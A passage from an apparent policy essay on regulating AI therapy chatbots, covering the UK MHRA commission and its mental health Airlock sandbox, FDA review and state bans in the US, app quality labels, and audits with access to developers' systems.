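### Britain's plans for medical AI

The MHRA, the British device regulator, set up an independent commission on medical AI in September 2025. One of the commission's central conclusions, published in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), was that regulators should monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use instead of relying too heavily on one assessment. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

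Several of the government's commitments would affect therapy chatbots:

- The MHRA will issue draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices.
- It will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.
- It will explore staged authorisation, in which the health service uses a promising product early under close supervision while researchers collect more evidence.
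- A timetable for all 44 recommendations will follow by spring 2027.

Staged authorisation could be particularly useful for a therapy chatbot. A regulator could first allow the fictional chatbot for 500 patients, with clinicians reading their conversations, and then gradually reduce this supervision if the clinicians rarely had to intervene. A conventional certificate doesn't phase out supervision in this way, although a notified body can attach conditions to it.

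HTN, a health technology news site, reports that the commission also recommended more transparency about AI in patients' care and better communication of safety concerns. BACP welcomes this focus in *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026) but insists that technology should complement human care, not replace it. BACP represents counsellors, who could lose work to chatbots, though patients may share its concern.

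These are plans for medical AI in general, and no therapy app has yet gone through a procedure based on them. They would not change what a notified body must do in the EU.

#### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE launched a regulatory sandbox for AI in mental health, a programme in which regulators and developers test evaluation methods together. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the sandbox aims to find out how to evaluate and regulate the safety measures in AI mental health products, what evidence regulators and the health service need, and which safeguards are proportionate. Clinicians and people with experience of mental illness will also take part.

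The current Airlock phase is still accepting applications and has no results yet. It is part of a wider digital mental health programme that has £2 million from Wellcome and runs until autumn 2028, according to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Newsletter June 2026* (2026). Eleven developers took part in earlier phases, which covered other kinds of medical AI. The reports on those phases, linked from the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, are not formal guidance.

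Taking part in the Airlock does not certify a product, and developers who volunteer may be more careful than average. The Airlock would help notified bodies mainly by providing worked examples. A public account of how regulators tested a generative therapy chatbot, which tests missed known faults and how much the work cost would help them judge the next application. The account would be much less useful if the failures were left out in order to protect the developers.

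The same programme is producing a British standard for clinical evidence on digital mental health products. Public consultation on the draft closed on 29 June 2026. The draft covers comparison groups, participants, safety, effectiveness, engagement and length of follow-up, most of which the EU's guidance, MDCG 2020-1, leaves to the assessor's judgement. If the final standard specifies when a waitlist is an acceptable comparison, assessors anywhere could use it as a reference.

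Other European countries may eventually share such methods. In November 2026, the World Health Organization's (WHO) regional office for Europe published its *Report of the Knowledge Community on Digital Mental Health Technology Regulation*, on balancing innovation, safety and trust. WHO can't certify or ban a therapy app, so its influence depends on national regulators.

### Federal review and state bans in the United States

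The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk. Developers pay it a fee but normally can't choose a more lenient reviewer. In 2024, it cleared Rejoyn, an app (not a generative chatbot) that adults with depression use alongside antidepressants. The developer's trial compared Rejoyn with a sham app, which is a harder test than comparing it with a waitlist.

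An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. It considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression, and then riskier versions, such as one available without a prescription. The committee's outside experts advise the agency but don't authorise products. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health at that time, and it appears not to have announced any authorisation by early December 2026.

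The FDA also publishes summaries of most of its authorisations, which describe the device's intended use and often the main test results. The EU requires no such summary for apps in classes IIa and IIb.

Hospitals and insurers can set their own requirements. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop in Washington where both groups met with developers and federal agencies to discuss what autonomous medical AI needs before wider use. Mental health chatbots were one of its two examples.

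Some US states use bans instead. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Their rules differ. Illinois prohibits AI from conducting therapy but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative work, while Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

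A ban doesn't require anyone to test an app, so it is quick to introduce and avoids the problem of weak assessments. But it treats a chatbot with a good trial the same as one with no evidence. If the rule depends on how companies present their products, a developer can also avoid it by calling the same chatbot a wellness companion, as it can under the MDR. People who can't afford a therapist may then use an app with fewer safeguards than the one the state has banned.

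### Labels for health apps

Ohu, Burrell and Jones (2025), in *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives*, describe a "regulatory vacuum" around wellness and therapy apps built on language models. Labels could cover these apps because an app doesn't need a medical purpose to receive one.

ISO/TS 82304-2, an international technical specification from 2021, covers both medical and wellness apps. A developer answers about 80 questions on health benefits and safety, ease of use, data security and technical reliability. The developer also supplies evidence, which an assessment organisation can check. The answers produce scores for a label modelled on the EU's energy label. Label2Enable, an EU-funded project, worked on a common certification scheme for the label, but it remains voluntary.

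The label's main advantage is that ordinary users can understand it. It could show at a glance that the fictional chatbot had good privacy but weak evidence of benefit. Its main weakness is that its questions are general. They could establish that the developer had a procedure for dangerous situations, but they don't test the chatbot in thousands of simulated crises. An overall score could also hide a serious fault, because an app that is pleasant to use and keeps data secure may still fail to recognise that a user is suicidal. A separate pass mark for crisis handling would prevent this.

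The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation on sharing health data, introduces a narrower label. It will be mandatory for wellness apps whose makers claim the apps can exchange data with electronic health records. The first obligations start in March 2029. The maker issues the label itself and enters the app in a public EU database, and national authorities can check whether the label is correct.

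This label covers data exchange and security. It would help a doctor know whether an app's mood scores will transfer properly into a patient's record, but not whether the app had improved the patient's mood. Some users could easily mistake an official-looking label for proof that an app works. Authorities currently have no complete list of wellness apps that handle health data. The database could help fill that gap, but it would miss a therapy chatbot whose maker claims no connection to health records.

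### Audits with access to the developer's systems

Labels and certificates rely heavily on documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine AI systems directly, and it distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send messages and read the replies. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. Auditors may also need information from outside the model, such as its documentation, training data and the developer's test results.

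For a therapy app, access to the system prompt, safety filter and version history would probably matter more than access to the parameters. Suppose the fictional chatbot misses 1% of disclosures of suicidal thoughts. The base model might miss 1% and the filter catch none of those, or the base model might miss 10% and the filter catch nine tenths of them. An auditor could not distinguish these cases just by chatting with the app, but could by turning off the filter. In the second case, the miss rate would rise from 1% to 10%, as it would if the filter broke.

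With the same access, an auditor could send one message 100 times to a fixed version, compare that version with the one patients are using, and look for failed conversations the developer had left out of its summary. These checks would address the weakest parts of notified-body assessment, which are that developers run their own tests and make changes nobody outside the company sees.

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or users' conversations. Developers could reduce this risk by letting auditors work on the company's computers, removing names from transcripts and making auditors legally liable for leaks. The company behind the base model may still refuse access, but an auditor can do most of the work above without the model's parameters.

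Auditors would also need an exact standard, such as a maximum acceptable rate of missed disclosures in a defined set of conversations. Otherwise, two auditors with full access could examine the same chatbot and disagree about whether it had passed. Ohu and colleagues propose a governance model for AI therapy that combines transparency, clinical risk management, attention to users' cultures and human oversight, but they present it as a starting point for research, and auditors would need something more exact.

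A notified body could commission such an audit of a certified app under its existing right to information from the manufacturer. Developers of wellness apps generally don't have to give outside auditors access to their systems. If audits remain voluntary, the developers who agree to them will tend to be those who expect a good result. App stores could change this by requiring an audit of every chatbot they list under mental health, whether or not its developer calls it a medical device.
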